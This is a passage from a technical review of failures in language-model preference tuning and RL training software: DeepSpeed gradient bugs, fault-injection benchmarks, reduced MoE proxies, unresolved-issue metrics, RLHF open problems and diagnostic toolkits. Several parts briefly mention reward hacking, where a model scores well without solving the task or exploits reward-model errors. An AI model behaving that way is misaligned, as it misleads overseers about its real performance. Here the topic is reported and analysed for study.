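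Using the same settings for every method may also have favoured some of them. All the methods had a learning rate of 0.000001, one-fiftieth of the rate Limozin and colleagues used for SFT, so SFT's tiny gain at 7 billion parameters may mean that the model had hardly trained. SimPO's settings look odd too. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, meeting the target would require the average log-probability per token to be 5 higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, which would make the chosen tokens about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected ones. Still, SimPO came first at the larger size with these settings.

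The framework also had a silent bug. Li repeated runs with different random seeds, but the code never passed the seed to PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which sets the order of the training examples, so the supposedly independent runs were usually identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After Li fixed the bug, the average was 49.08%.

Li retrained the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and found the same rankings. The reversal comes from the 7-billion-parameter results, which still show no variation between seeds, so each result probably reflects only one ordering of the training examples. At 3 billion parameters, two correct DPO runs differed by 4 points, twice SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion.

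The bug may also affect the comparison of variants. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same value on all five seeds, which suggests that training was identical across seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores, which differ across seeds for all 20 losses even though the evaluation involved no randomness.

A shared framework removes differences between libraries, but not errors within the framework. One model scored 19.6% before training and 0.15% after training with CISPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and the training logs contained undefined values. The cause could be the method, its settings or the framework's implementation. Checking the result in a second library would help separate these explanations.

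Some differences remained on the shared software. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was clearly worse than DPO on the task used for training. But across SFT, four preference-tuning methods and a version of GRPO, average scores on three general benchmarks differed by less than half a point. Li's runs used ZeRO stage 3, so they avoided the DeepSpeed optimizer bug. With stage 2 and the optimizer in CPU memory, the bug would have discarded seven eighths of the gradients for every method, because each update used eight micro-batches.

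### Breaking training on purpose

Repairs can measure only faults that somebody has already found. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, instead created faults to test whether software could recognise them from the training logs. Their benchmark has 16 types of fault in five families:

| Family | Injected faults |
|---|---|
| Reward | inflated rewards, rewards near zero, reward hacking (scoring well without solving the task) |
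| Generated text | empty answers, repetition, answers that are too short, answers that are too long |
| Optimization | runaway drift from the reference model, updates that nearly stop, loss of randomness |
| Credit assignment | wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, delayed rewards credited to the wrong steps |
| Tools and environment | failed tool calls, corrupted observations, episodes that end wrongly |

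The researchers modified OpenRLHF so that a controller could inject faults into rollouts, rewards, updates or tool calls during training. The faults could be strong or weak, come and go, grow gradually or start late. The model was learning an arithmetic task, so the setting is closer to training with verifiable rewards than to RLHF. The benchmark contains 320 runs with obvious ("easy") faults, 448 with subtle ("hard") ones, and 11 normal runs.

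Zhang and colleagues also built a system to detect, diagnose and repair the faults. It learns from normal runs how signals such as the reward, the drift from the reference model and the randomness of the answers usually change, then looks for departures from those patterns. It detected 79% of the easy faults and 59% of the hard ones.

Nearly every alarm was correct, but nearly every run was faulty, so even alarms raised at random would have been mostly correct. The published percentages imply one false alarm. If the researchers tested all 11 normal runs, the false-alarm rate was 9%, though 11 runs are too few to estimate it well. In ordinary work, where most runs are normal, such a rate could produce more false alarms than real ones.

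The imbalance also makes the main detection score, F1, misleading. F1 combines the share of faults detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The system scored 74% on the hard faults, but a program that labeled every run faulty would have scored about 99%.

The diagnosis results are more informative because the system had to choose among the 16 types. Its average F1 score was 85.5% for easy faults and 42.2% for hard ones. Hard credit-assignment faults were the most difficult to diagnose because the reward and the other main signals looked almost normal. Earlier diagnosis methods, designed for cloud software, mostly failed on the hard faults.

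To repair faults, a language model read the diagnosis and changed the training settings. The fault became less severe in 46% of cases, but the median case became slightly worse. Reward faults worsened the most, with a median increase in severity of 63%. This isn't surprising if the fault is in code that the language model can't change, since adjusting the learning rate, for example, can't correct a reward function that returns the wrong number.

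### Reproducing failures on a smaller model

Developers who can see that something is wrong may still be unable to afford to reproduce it. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make this cheaper for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers removed most of the experts and left the rest of the model unchanged.

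To choose which experts to keep, they ran sample text through the model and measured how similar the experts were in their router weights, how often the router chose them together, and the kind of input they received. They grouped similar experts and kept the most frequently used one from each group, without retraining.

| Model | Experts per layer | Processors | Time per training step | Maths accuracy before training |
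|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16 | 129 seconds | 93.5% |
| Reduced version | 48 | 8 | 115 seconds | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 | 512 | 50 minutes | 95.0% |
| Reduced version | 16 | 64 | 12 minutes | 58.5% |

Using a small model in place of DeepSeek-V3.2 cut processor time per step by a factor of 33. Accuracy also fell sharply, but the small model only needs to fail in the same way as the large one.

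Wang and colleagues injected two faults into GRPO runs on maths problems. The first lowered the precision of a number used to calculate the rollouts' token probabilities. This increased both the mismatch between the engine and the trainer and the divergence, in the original Qwen model and in its 48-expert version. The second fault switched off updates to the trained model, and the reward stopped improving in both versions.

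They counted a fault as reproduced if both models showed the same kind of problem and it changed in the same direction over time. The second test is almost certain to meet this standard, because no model can learn without updates. The first test is better evidence, although simply keeping the most-used experts also reproduced its fault. It was also run on the Qwen model, whose reduced version saved about 55% of the processor time, so it doesn't show that a 33-fold saving would preserve the same faults.

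A smaller model is useful when a failure depends on numerical precision or on how the router chooses experts. For many bookkeeping errors, a simpler test is enough, as the three-layer DeepSpeed test shows. Shrinking the model could also hide some problems, such as running out of memory.

### Whether injected faults resemble reported ones

Zhang and colleagues based their categories mainly on research about how reinforcement learning goes wrong, not on bug reports. Many of the categories describe symptoms rather than causes. "Runaway drift", for example, could come from a high learning rate, a missing penalty or a faulty probability calculation, and each needs a different repair. Wang and colleagues started from problems they had met while training on Huawei's Ascend processors. Their categories include failed weight transfers and precision errors, which are closer to what users report, but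 the researchers don't say how often each problem occurred.

| Reported fault | Closest injected fault | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and trainer calculate different probabilities | reduced precision (Wang and colleagues) | small |
| Optimizer receives only some of the gradients | updates that nearly stop (Zhang and colleagues) | with the real bug, the model kept learning from part of the data |
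| Engine keeps old weights | no updates (Wang and colleagues) | with the real bug, the trainer's model still changed |
| Software records a missing reward as zero | rewards near zero (Zhang and colleagues) | the real fault may affect only a few answers |
| Mean-of-means loss | none | |
| Bad answers labelled "chosen" | none | |
| DPO pairs that become identical when truncated | none | |

The injected faults are generally more severe and easier to see than real ones. Zhang and colleagues kept a run only if a program confirmed that the fault had produced the expected signs, which excludes faults that leave the log looking normal. Most hard runs lasted 40 steps and the normal ones 20, but some of the memory failures that Verma reported appeared only after 100 steps or more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real failures may be more varied and harder to separate.

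Results on subtle faults would therefore probably be even weaker in real training. The injected faults represent preference tuning least well, since neither set includes damaged preference pairs, a badly fitted reward model or an error in the DPO loss. Limozin and colleagues' comparison covers only two faults, but both were real, and the researchers could measure their effect on the finished model.

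## Which problems stay unresolved

No known study has followed a set of preference-tuning problems to see how many were eventually solved. Researchers have measured unresolved problems in broader fields, but they define "unresolved" in several ways, each of which can mislead.

### Four meanings of "unresolved"

On question sites, "unresolved" usually means that a question has no accepted answer, which depends on the asker coming back to mark one. Morovati and colleagues noticed that some askers had posted their own solution without marking it, and that some questions without an accepted answer were off-topic and had negative scores. The measure therefore overstates how many problems stay unsolved.

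An accepted answer can hide an unsolved problem, because acceptance shows only that the asker was satisfied. For example, a user may accept advice to change the learning rate because the DPO loss then starts falling, even though the run still uses the wrong reference model.

Researchers often count the issues still open on a project's issue tracker, but that count depends partly on how the project manages its list. Asgari and colleagues include two projects that help language models look up documents, RAGFlow (6,186 issues) and LlamaIndex (6,833 issues). Almost half of RAGFlow's issues were open, compared with 4% of LlamaIndex's. Differences in how hard the problems were to solve are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

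A closed issue may still be unsolved, because many projects use a bot to close inactive threads. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) examines one that adds a label and a warning after a set period without activity, then closes the thread if there is still none. In 20 large projects, the bot acted more often on pull requests that were complex, came from newcomers or had long reviews. In six of the projects, it acted on more than half of the open pull requests in an average month.

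The study covers only pull requests, and none of its 20 projects is a tuning library. But most projects that use the bot apply it to both issues and pull requests, according to earlier research that Khatoonabadi and colleagues cite. If it affects issues in the same way, some of the hardest problems will be counted as closed.

Automatic closing might also explain why LangChain breakages in the agent study took months to close but nearly all eventually closed. A bot that closed threads after about three months of inactivity would produce this pattern. This is only a guess, because Asgari and colleagues don't report why the issues closed.

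People also close issues too early. In March 2025, a TRL user asked the maintainers to reopen issue 3049 because the problem "still stands". The user had fixed it only in a separate copy of the code.

The fourth meaning covers problems that return, or survive elsewhere, after a fix. Safety CLI's copy of TRL's release notes lists an example from preference tuning. The DPO trainer had an auxiliary loss that helps mixture-of-experts models spread tokens more evenly among their experts, but its weight was always zero during training, so it had no effect. The next pull request fixed the same fault in the trainers for four related methods, BCO, CPO, KTO and ORPO.

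One contributor made both repairs, so the fault probably didn't last long in the other trainers. Developers had documented the loss-averaging bug by 2024, but it was still in OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory in April 2026, so someone who checked only the first library to fix it would have thought the problem was solved.

### The selection argument

Many researchers avoid uncertain cases by studying only problems with a known solution, which limits what they can conclude:

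1. Five of the seven large bug studies left out open issues, and three of the five required a fix.
2. Morovati and colleagues removed questions without an accepted answer, because they couldn't tell whether the other answers were correct.
3. A sample of solved problems looks the same whether ten or ten thousand others remain unsolved.
4. Such a sample therefore can't show what share of problems stays unsolved.
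5. If some kinds of problem are harder to solve than others, the sample also gives a distorted picture of which kinds are common.

The distortion can be large. Suppose users report 60 crashes and 40 cases in which training finishes but produces a bad model. If developers solve 80% of the crashes and 20% of the bad-model cases, a sample of solved problems contains 48 crashes and 8 bad models. Bad models make up 40% of the reports but only 14% of the sample. In general, the share of solved problems that are of kind $k$ is

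$$q_k = \frac{p_k s_k}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

where $p_k$ is that kind's share of all reports and $s_k$ is the chance that someone solves it. Researchers who see only solved cases know $q_k$ but not $s_k$, so they can't work back to $p_k$.

Another part of Morovati and colleagues' study suggests that closed issues can miss common problems. The researchers searched the 100 most popular deep reinforcement-learning projects on GitHub for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex" in documentation, commit messages and closed issues. They found 746 matches and read 254 of the commits and issues. None described a challenge of developing such programs, and the closed issues were mostly requests for help with using the software. Yet most of the developers they surveyed had faced problems with rewards. The contrast is striking, although the search words are a weak test because people rarely describe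 a bug as a "challenge".

The selection argument applies mainly to samples of fixed bugs. Yu et al. and Mu et al. included open reports, and most of the forum studies kept unanswered questions.

### Whether hard solved cases can stand in for unsolved ones

One reply is that bugs that were fixed slowly should resemble those still unresolved, because a bug that took a year to fix was unsolved for most of that year. The DeepSpeed optimizer bug supports this, since it went unfixed for so long but can now be included in a study of fixed bugs.

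If slow cases were a good substitute for unresolved ones, the topics that take longest to resolve should also have the highest shares of unresolved problems. Asgari and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Across their seven Stack Overflow topics, the rank correlation between the median wait and the share of questions without an accepted answer is about 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across their 13 GitHub topics, the correlation between the median time to close and the share of issues still open is about zero.

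Two unusual topics strongly affect the GitHub result: the policy and template issues, which either closed quickly or stayed open, and the LangChain breakages. Without them, the correlation is about 0.45. There are too few topics for a precise estimate, but slow cases seem to be a better guide to unanswered questions than to open issues.

Solved bugs also differ from unsolved ones in ways that the waiting time doesn't capture. Developers can usually fix a bug only after somebody has reproduced it or found the faulty line, which is difficult if the bug appears only with private data, on eight large GPUs or after several hours of training. Some problems can't be fixed in code. If annotators misunderstood their instructions, the developer needs new preference data, and no merged pull request will record that solution. Bugs that were fixed slowly are therefore a reasonable proxy for unsolved software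 faults, but a poor one for problems with data or human judgement.

### Unanswered questions

Studies that kept unanswered questions in their samples give more direct evidence of which problems stay unresolved. On Stack Overflow, roughly four in five questions about fine-tuning OpenAI's models or using Llama models had no accepted answer, but neither category separates preference tuning from other topics.

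The largest count comes from the chat service Discord. Fathollahzadeh, El Mezouar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Refining Developer Questions using LLM-Based Named Entity Recognition*, classified 29,182 Discord questions and found 22,748 (77.95%) unresolved. Nearly all came from general channels for the Python and Go programming languages, and the rest from channels for Racket and Clojure. The percentage measures how often questions go unresolved in busy technical chatrooms, not how often preference tuning fails.

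Discord has no button for accepting an answer, so the researchers used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to classify each conversation as resolved or unresolved. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of the 400 conversations checked, where "resolved" meant that the question had received a relevant answer. If its error rate were the same across all the conversations, the true unresolved share would be between 71% and 85%.

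The definition of "resolved" is a larger source of uncertainty. A relevant answer may not have worked, so some "resolved" problems probably weren't solved. Some people with "unresolved" problems may have found a solution later without reporting it in the chat. An earlier study of the chat service Gitter, which Fathollahzadeh and colleagues cite, found that only around 40% of questions went unanswered.

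The type of question made some difference:

| Type of question | Share resolved |
|---|---|
| How to use a function or library | 33.6% |
| Errors, often with an error trace | 25.6% |
| Unexpected behaviour that the asker can't explain | 22.0% |
| Requests for a review or a better solution | 18.8% |

A preference-tuning run that finishes but makes the model worse would count as unexpected behaviour. Most questions about unexpected behaviour went unresolved, as did most questions about errors. Questions about errors were resolved more often by less than four percentage points, perhaps because an error message makes the cause easier to find.

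Researchers could attempt a similar count for preference tuning. Hugging Face's *trl metrics* contains about 11,800 comments from TRL's tracker, up to July 2025. The dataset records each comment's author, date, text and issue number, but not whether anyone solved the problem. It also mixes issues with pull requests and includes automatic messages, so researchers would have to sort and read the threads.

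### The problems researchers named in 2023

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists 23 unsolved problems, drawn from published research rather than user reports. Ten concern human feedback, five the reward model, six the policy (the language model being trained), and two the difficulty of training the reward model and policy together.

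Casper and colleagues call 13 of the problems tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. They call the other ten fundamental, because fully solving them would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that some cases are borderline.

The list overlaps surprisingly little with the trackers:

| Problem in the 2023 list | Classification | Closest user reports |
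|---|---|---|
| Annotators make simple mistakes | tractable | the UltraFeedback scoring error, though its judge was GPT-4 |
| People disagree, but the reward model gives one score | fundamental | none |
| The model exploits errors in the reward model | fundamental | few; most evidence comes from research |
| Reward models are hard to evaluate | tractable | few |
| Reinforcement learning is unstable | tractable | many, mostly from training with verifiable rewards |
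| Answers become less varied | tractable | repeated text, though often from template or engine faults |

Casper and colleagues' 2023 list covers problems that can occur even when the software works as intended. Tracker users mostly report software faults, and the list omits the wrong chat templates, missing end tokens and lost gradients they describe. The two kinds of problem can be hard to tell apart. For example, a developer could blame reinforcement learning for an unstable run when the cause is that the inference engine and trainer are calculating different probabilities.

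Newer methods avoid some of the listed problems. DPO needs no separate reward model, so it avoids the problems of training one alongside the policy. But it still learns from the same judgements, and it introduced a problem that isn't on the list, in which the probability of chosen answers falls during training. Verifiable rewards avoid human error where a program can check the answer, but they don't help much with advice or style.

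AI judges make feedback cheaper, but their judgements can differ from people's. Casper and colleagues cite three sets of experiments in which the two differed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Training on AI feedback also leaves open which values the judge should apply, a point *Helpful or Safe?* makes about UltraFeedback.

### Why trackers say little about human preferences

The record of disagreement between annotators is normally lost before training begins. The data file for DPO contains a chosen and a rejected answer, but not whether the vote was unanimous or close. Casper and colleagues report rates of 63% to 77% in three major RLHF projects for agreement among annotators and between annotators and researchers.

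Disagreement does affect the training log, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one answer in every pair. A perfect reward model would give that answer a 70% probability, and its average loss would be

$$-0.7\log 0.7 - 0.3\log 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

A loss of 0.61 is not much below the starting value of 0.693. A user who sees the loss level off there might try different learning rates, although no setting can remove disagreement between people's preferences.

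Majority votes can also favour the wrong answer, even when everyone wants the same thing. Casper and colleagues give an example in which option A is always worth 1. Annotators value option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its benefits and value it at 0. B is worth at least 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to prefer A, even though nothing in the software has failed.

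Reward hacking is even less likely to lead to a bug report, because the reward rises as the user hoped. Someone has to read the answers to notice that they haven't improved, and even careful readers can miss problems. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If a user does notice, the fault may lie in the reward model or its data, in which case the maintainers of the training library have nothing to fix.

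Questions about whose preferences count arise even earlier, when a company recruits annotators. According to Casper and colleagues, about half the annotators in an early OpenAI project were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Someone who thinks a model reflects too narrow a group can't usefully report that on the issue tracker of a training library such as TRL or verl.

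Outsiders rarely get to examine the data either. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences for training models. Data suppliers' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. The data is also expensive, and a contract of about \$500,000 is considered one of the smaller ones.

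Argilla's staff could find the UltraFeedback error because anyone could download the answers, scores and critiques. Only a company's employees or its data supplier could find a similar error in its private human preference data. The evidence from issue trackers therefore covers public, AI-generated preferences better than the human preferences that RLHF was designed to use.

Casper and colleagues proposed that companies disclose how they select and train annotators, how consistent the annotators' judgements are, and how the reward model handles disagreement. They suggested giving sensitive details privately to auditors. Even without the raw data, this information would help outsiders assess whether a reward model represents a real consensus.

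### Failures that nobody can trace

Interviews can uncover problems that people don't post about. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from February to May 2025 with 19 people who work on language-model products about how they test those products. Seventeen said they had trouble turning test results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell what had caused a bad result.

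A tester found one team's chatbot patronising. The team accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Another participant said it was hard to improve a system that scores 4.6 out of ten for unknown reasons. A third asked, "Which dials do I change?" Some teams found it easier to start again, and others released products with known faults.

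Most of the people interviewed use finished models through an online service, so the interviews concern testing, not preference tuning. But when people train models, a failure can have even more causes, including the preference pairs, the chat template, the reward model, $\beta$ and the generation engine. They may not know which project's issue tracker to use, or whether the software is at fault. Mu and colleagues found similar confusion in their interviews about training software.

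In a Hugging Face forum thread, *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a user reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had the same test results after PPO training with TRL as before. The share of exact matches was 0.0428571 both times, and three scores for overlap with the reference texts were identical to six decimal places.

The user reported that PPO had failed to improve the model, which got identical test scores before and after training. Identical scores make it more likely that both tests used the same weights than that the reward was weak or the learning rate too low, because even a small change in the weights would usually alter a few words somewhere in the test answers. The software may never have updated the adapter, or the second test may have loaded the old one. Comparing the two sets of weights would be a sensible first check, whatever the source of the reward.

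## How the evidence can guide tools and research

Bug reports have led to fixes, new defaults and warnings in preference-tuning software. Two tools from early 2026, the Post-Training Toolkit and AlignTune, came mainly from their developers' own experience, and nobody seems to have measured whether either saves users time.

### From a report to a repair

The simplest route from a report to a repair starts with a user who can reproduce the problem. One DeepSpeed user's loss fell to zero at the third training step with ZeRO stage 2 but not with stage 3, a symptom someone else had already reported as issue 7188. This user ran a series of experiments and traced it to a pair of memory buffers that DeepSpeed swapped without synchronizing them properly. The developers merged the repair as *fix #7188*. The fault was in software that preference tuning shares with other kinds of training.

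In August 2026, issue 8224 led to a merged fix in the same way. Some losses combine two passes through the same model, and DeepSpeed divided the gradient from only one of them by the number of micro-batches. In a run with eight micro-batches, the gradient from the other pass would have had eight times its proper weight.

A correct report isn't always enough to get a bug fixed. The DeepSpeed optimizer bug went unrepaired for about a year and a half after a comment first identified it. When Limozin and colleagues submitted their fix, they included a plot of gradient sizes for the faulty code, the repaired code, a run with the optimizer on the GPU and a run in verl. According to DeepSpeed's record of the change, the repaired code's gradient sizes matched those of the last two.

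Developers can also change a default so that users avoid a problem without knowing about it. But a default that suits one setup can cause problems in another. In late 2025, TRL began automatically choosing how to place a model on the available devices and which number format to load it in. Hugging Face's release notes list a later fix that turned off automatic placement for DeepSpeed users, because DeepSpeed divides the model itself.

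The automatic number format could have caused a less noticeable problem. It normally keeps the stored model's format, often bfloat16, in which rounding can cancel DPO's small updates. TRL now defaults to 32-bit precision, so the developers have evidently changed the default again. There is no count of how many runs either setting affected.

Such changes spread quickly because Unsloth and Axolotl, another fine-tuning library, build on TRL. Hugging Face acknowledges that a changed default in TRL can become "someone else's incident".

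### Warnings during a run

On 28 January 2026, Hugging Face announced that TRL had integrated the Post-Training Toolkit, a set of diagnostics from Microsoft. Users add one callback, a piece of code that the trainer runs at set points. For DPO, it records the loss, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, the gap between the two rewards, and the log-probabilities of both answers. The log-probabilities can show that the chosen answer is becoming less likely even while the loss falls.

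If a run crashes, the Post-Training Toolkit saves a file with the reason, the last step and the final measurements. Users can also let it stop a run when it detects a critical problem. In an example from Hugging Face's *Post-Training Toolkit Integration*, the DPO loss is stuck near 0.693, and the toolkit warns that the model may not be learning. It recommends raising the learning rate two- to fivefold, checking the data or reducing $\beta$.

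The warning is useful, but the advice addresses only some of the possible causes. A higher learning rate can't help if the adapter is frozen or truncation has made the two answers identical. Reducing $\beta$ could even make progress harder to see. If training has produced a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios, the loss is 0.474 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but 0.576 when $\beta$ is 0.05. The listed measurements also probably wouldn't reveal the UltraFeedback scoring error.

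The toolkit grew out of a problem Microsoft saw when training its own agents that use tools. The company's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how average measurements stayed steady while a small share of tokens received increasingly extreme updates, mostly in text that followed a tool call.

An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose one token in ten follows a tool call, and the log-ratio between the trained and reference models grows from 0.1 to 1 for a fifth of those tokens but stays at 0.1 for all the others. The average over all tokens rises only from 0.1 to 0.118. But the 95th percentile for tokens after a tool call (the value that 95% of them don't exceed) rises from 0.1 to 1. The toolkit therefore tracks the two kinds of text separately.

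Microsoft reproduced the pattern in a deliberately small experiment and suppressed it by restricting the tools' output. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't show that the toolkit helps train better models. The experiment also concerns reinforcement learning for agents, not preference tuning. Neither the company's article nor the TRL documentation mentions a systematic study of bug reports.

Other diagnostic tools have measured results, but not from ordinary users. Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on known errors in generation engines, and Zhang and colleagues tested their repair system on injected faults.

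Hugging Face also plans to build warnings into TRL. One example is a warning that the learning signal "has collapsed" because the rewards in a GRPO group have a standard deviation of only 0.01. That makes sense when a program scores answers as 0 or 1. When a learned reward model gives such close scores, GRPO may instead amplify the noise in them, so RLHF users would need a different threshold and explanation.

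### AlignTune and the gap in research

Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built AlignTune to give users a single interface to TRL and Unsloth. To justify it, they point to interference between the two libraries, reward code scattered across projects, and training pipelines that other people can't reproduce. They cite no study of bug reports or forum posts.

The interference arises because loading Unsloth replaces parts of the Transformers library. A TRL run in the same environment may then use the replacements, so identical settings can give different results depending on which library the program loaded first. AlignTune loads Unsloth only on request and blocks it when a user selects TRL. It also checks the configuration before training and estimates how much memory the run will need.

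To test the isolation, Lyngkhoi and colleagues compared TRL under AlignTune with TRL in an environment without Unsloth. They report that speed, memory use and results matched, which suggests that the isolation works. But they didn't include a run in which Unsloth interfered with TRL, so the test doesn't show how much harm the interference does.

They also trained models through both TRL and Unsloth and got similar results, using DPO on one model and GRPO on another. They conclude that the choice of library doesn't distort comparisons between methods. This evidence is limited because Unsloth builds on TRL's trainers, so the two could share an error.

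A separate demonstration applied DPO to a wealth-management assistant after SFT. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, rose from 0.2690 to 0.2692, while another overlap measure fell slightly. These results provide little evidence that the preference stage helped, and the demonstration doesn't test whether AlignTune users make fewer mistakes.

AlignTune's configuration checks still address a problem that the bug studies found repeatedly and that other research has largely neglected. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 301 studies of how to run reinforcement learning efficiently and reliably, and sorted them into five stages of training and 18 topics.

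Zhang and colleagues cite two studies, one of them AlignTune, when discussing configuration validation, and 25 when discussing faster rollouts. Yet user configuration and usage errors caused about a quarter of the failures in Yu and colleagues' sample of user reports. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Zhang and colleagues searched for titles containing words such as "efficiency" and "rollout", but not "configuration" or "bug". They also worked from research papers rather than issue trackers, so they couldn't show which problems users meet most often.

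### A small ranking

Maintainers with limited time need some way to compare problems. One simple score multiplies the number of reports by the hours lost per case and the share of cases that stay unresolved. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Problem | Reports per month | Hours lost per case | Share unresolved | Score | Assumed share of cases reported | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
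| Crash from incompatible versions | 100 | 6 | 20% | 120 | 50% | 240 |
| Wrong chat template | 30 | 20 | 30% | 180 | 25% | 720 |
| Optimizer loses gradients | 2 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 2% | 5,000 |

The crash comes first by number of reports, and the template error comes first by the simple score. The lost gradients come last both times. The adjusted score allows for unreported cases:

$$S = \frac{n}{r} \times c \times u$$

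Here $n$ is the number of reports, $r$ is the share of cases that users report, $c$ is the cost per case and $u$ is the unresolved share. Users notice nearly every crash, but few notice missing gradients. With the assumed reporting rates, missing gradients move from last place to first.

The new order depends heavily on $r$. If users reported more than about 14% of the lost-gradient cases, the template error would rank first again. The small number of reports adds uncertainty. If reports arrive independently, a count of two in one month is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 a month. That puts the adjusted score for lost gradients between about 600 and 18,000, and the lower end is below the score for the template error.

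Researchers could estimate $r$ for a fault they already understand. For the DeepSpeed optimizer bug, they could count the published training configurations that met all the conditions for it and compare that count with the number of reports. They could also survey users, as Morovati and colleagues did for reinforcement learning in games and simulations. Without some such estimate, anyone who ranks problems by reports is assuming that users are equally likely to report every problem.

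### Whether posts should set priorities

The number of reports depends on who uses a library and who posts. TRL had more than 800 times as many monthly downloads as OpenRLHF (3 million versus 3,600) in Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison, but only about three times as many issues in Griggs and Moritz's count six months earlier. Downloads are a poor count of users, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly and some people install software in other ways. But the difference is far too large to treat issue counts as failure rates.

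Hobbyists and students probably also outnumber people from large laboratories among those who post. Their difficulties with one small GPU may have little bearing on training with thousands. Large laboratories mostly keep their failures private, and Hugging Face says that TRL's developers cannot see most uses of it. A ranking based on public posts would therefore favour common problems in public software, especially those that cause a crash.

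Some developers publish their failures. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model found that a mismatch between training and generation had stopped the reward from rising. They compared the two layer by layer and traced most of the error to the model's output layer. The reward rose again after they calculated that layer in 32-bit precision. The same mismatch could affect reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, but nobody could have found this case through a public issue tracker alone.

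Public reports also have advantages over private knowledge. Anyone can read them, language models can sort thousands of them cheaply, and their dates and version numbers help researchers work out which releases contained a fault. Whether the reporter is a hobbyist may not matter much, because researchers often run the same code.

A fault like the DeepSpeed bug can spread from one paper to others. The bug weakened the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline for LUFFY, among other methods, and Limozin and colleagues list six later methods that followed LUFFY's SFT setup. The developers of one, Prefix-RFT, also reused LUFFY's baseline scores. A student's report of missing gradients could therefore have helped correct several research papers, although these concerned SFT and verifiable rewards, not preference tuning.

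On balance, posts are a good way to find faults and decide what to test, but a poor guide to dividing a budget between problems. A reproducible report of a silent error in a widely used routine deserves attention even if nobody else has reported it. Counts of posts are more useful for comparing similar problems within one library, such as two kinds of installation failure, because the same people are likely to report both.

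### Forms, logs and tests

Better issue forms would make individual reports easier to compare. For preference tuning, a form should ask for:

- the training method and the source of the reward, if there is one;
- the versions of the tuning library, the distributed-training software and the generation engine;
- the number format, the ZeRO stage, where the optimizer runs and the number of micro-batches;
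- the reference model and the loss at the first step;
- one complete training example, including the chat template's markers.

The third item would have captured most of the conditions for the DeepSpeed optimizer bug. Recording the source of the reward would also let researchers separate GRPO runs that use preferences from those that use verifiable rewards.

Long forms discourage people from reporting failures, so the software should fill in most of the answers. The Post-Training Toolkit's crash file would be a good starting point. The example in the toolkit's documentation contains measurements but no software versions or settings, which developers could add. Users would still have to remove private data before posting the file.

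Developers could also publish complete logs of failed runs, along with the examples of normal behaviour that users told Mu and colleagues they wanted. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording model versions and configuration changes alongside the measurements, because similar changes in the reward can have different causes. They also want researchers to test diagnostic tools on models, tasks and reward types that the tools' makers haven't used.

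Limozin and colleagues call for comparisons across libraries, but for DPO it is hard to find libraries that are truly independent. Hugging Face's comparison, together with what is known about the layers underneath, gives this picture:

| Library | DPO code | Distributed-training software |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | its own | DeepSpeed or FSDP |
| LLaMA-Factory | from TRL | includes DeepSpeed and FSDP |
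| Unsloth, Axolotl | built on TRL | varies |
| OpenRLHF | separate | DeepSpeed |
| OAT | separate | DeepSpeed |
| torchtune | separate | FSDP |
| verl | none listed | FSDP or Megatron |

A comparison between TRL and LLaMA-Factory could miss an error in the DPO code they share. OpenRLHF has separate DPO code, but if TRL also runs on DeepSpeed, both could lose the same gradients. Torchtune would be more independent, although its latest release was 11 months old in March 2026. A useful test could be to train the same small model on the same pairs in two libraries for a few dozen steps, then compare the loss, the size of the gradients and the log-probabilities of both answers.

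Developers need tests within each library too. Hugging Face duplicates code between TRL's trainers to make each method easier to read and change, so developers may have to repeat a fix in several trainers, as they did with the auxiliary loss for mixture-of-experts models.

### Learning from sessions with coding agents

Some developers publish their conversations with AI systems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with AI agents that could edit files and run commands. The sessions came from 1,639 code repositories and cover software development in general, so the study is relevant here mainly for its method.

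The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer had corrected an agent or objected to its work. A second pass checked whether the conversation supported each finding, and rejected nearly half of them. Some of the rejected findings were the model's own criticisms of an agent, where the developer hadn't complained. Others attributed a fault to the agent that couldn't be established from the log. After this check, 16,118 episodes remained, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. Anyone who uses a language model to mine issue trackers should probably add a similar check.

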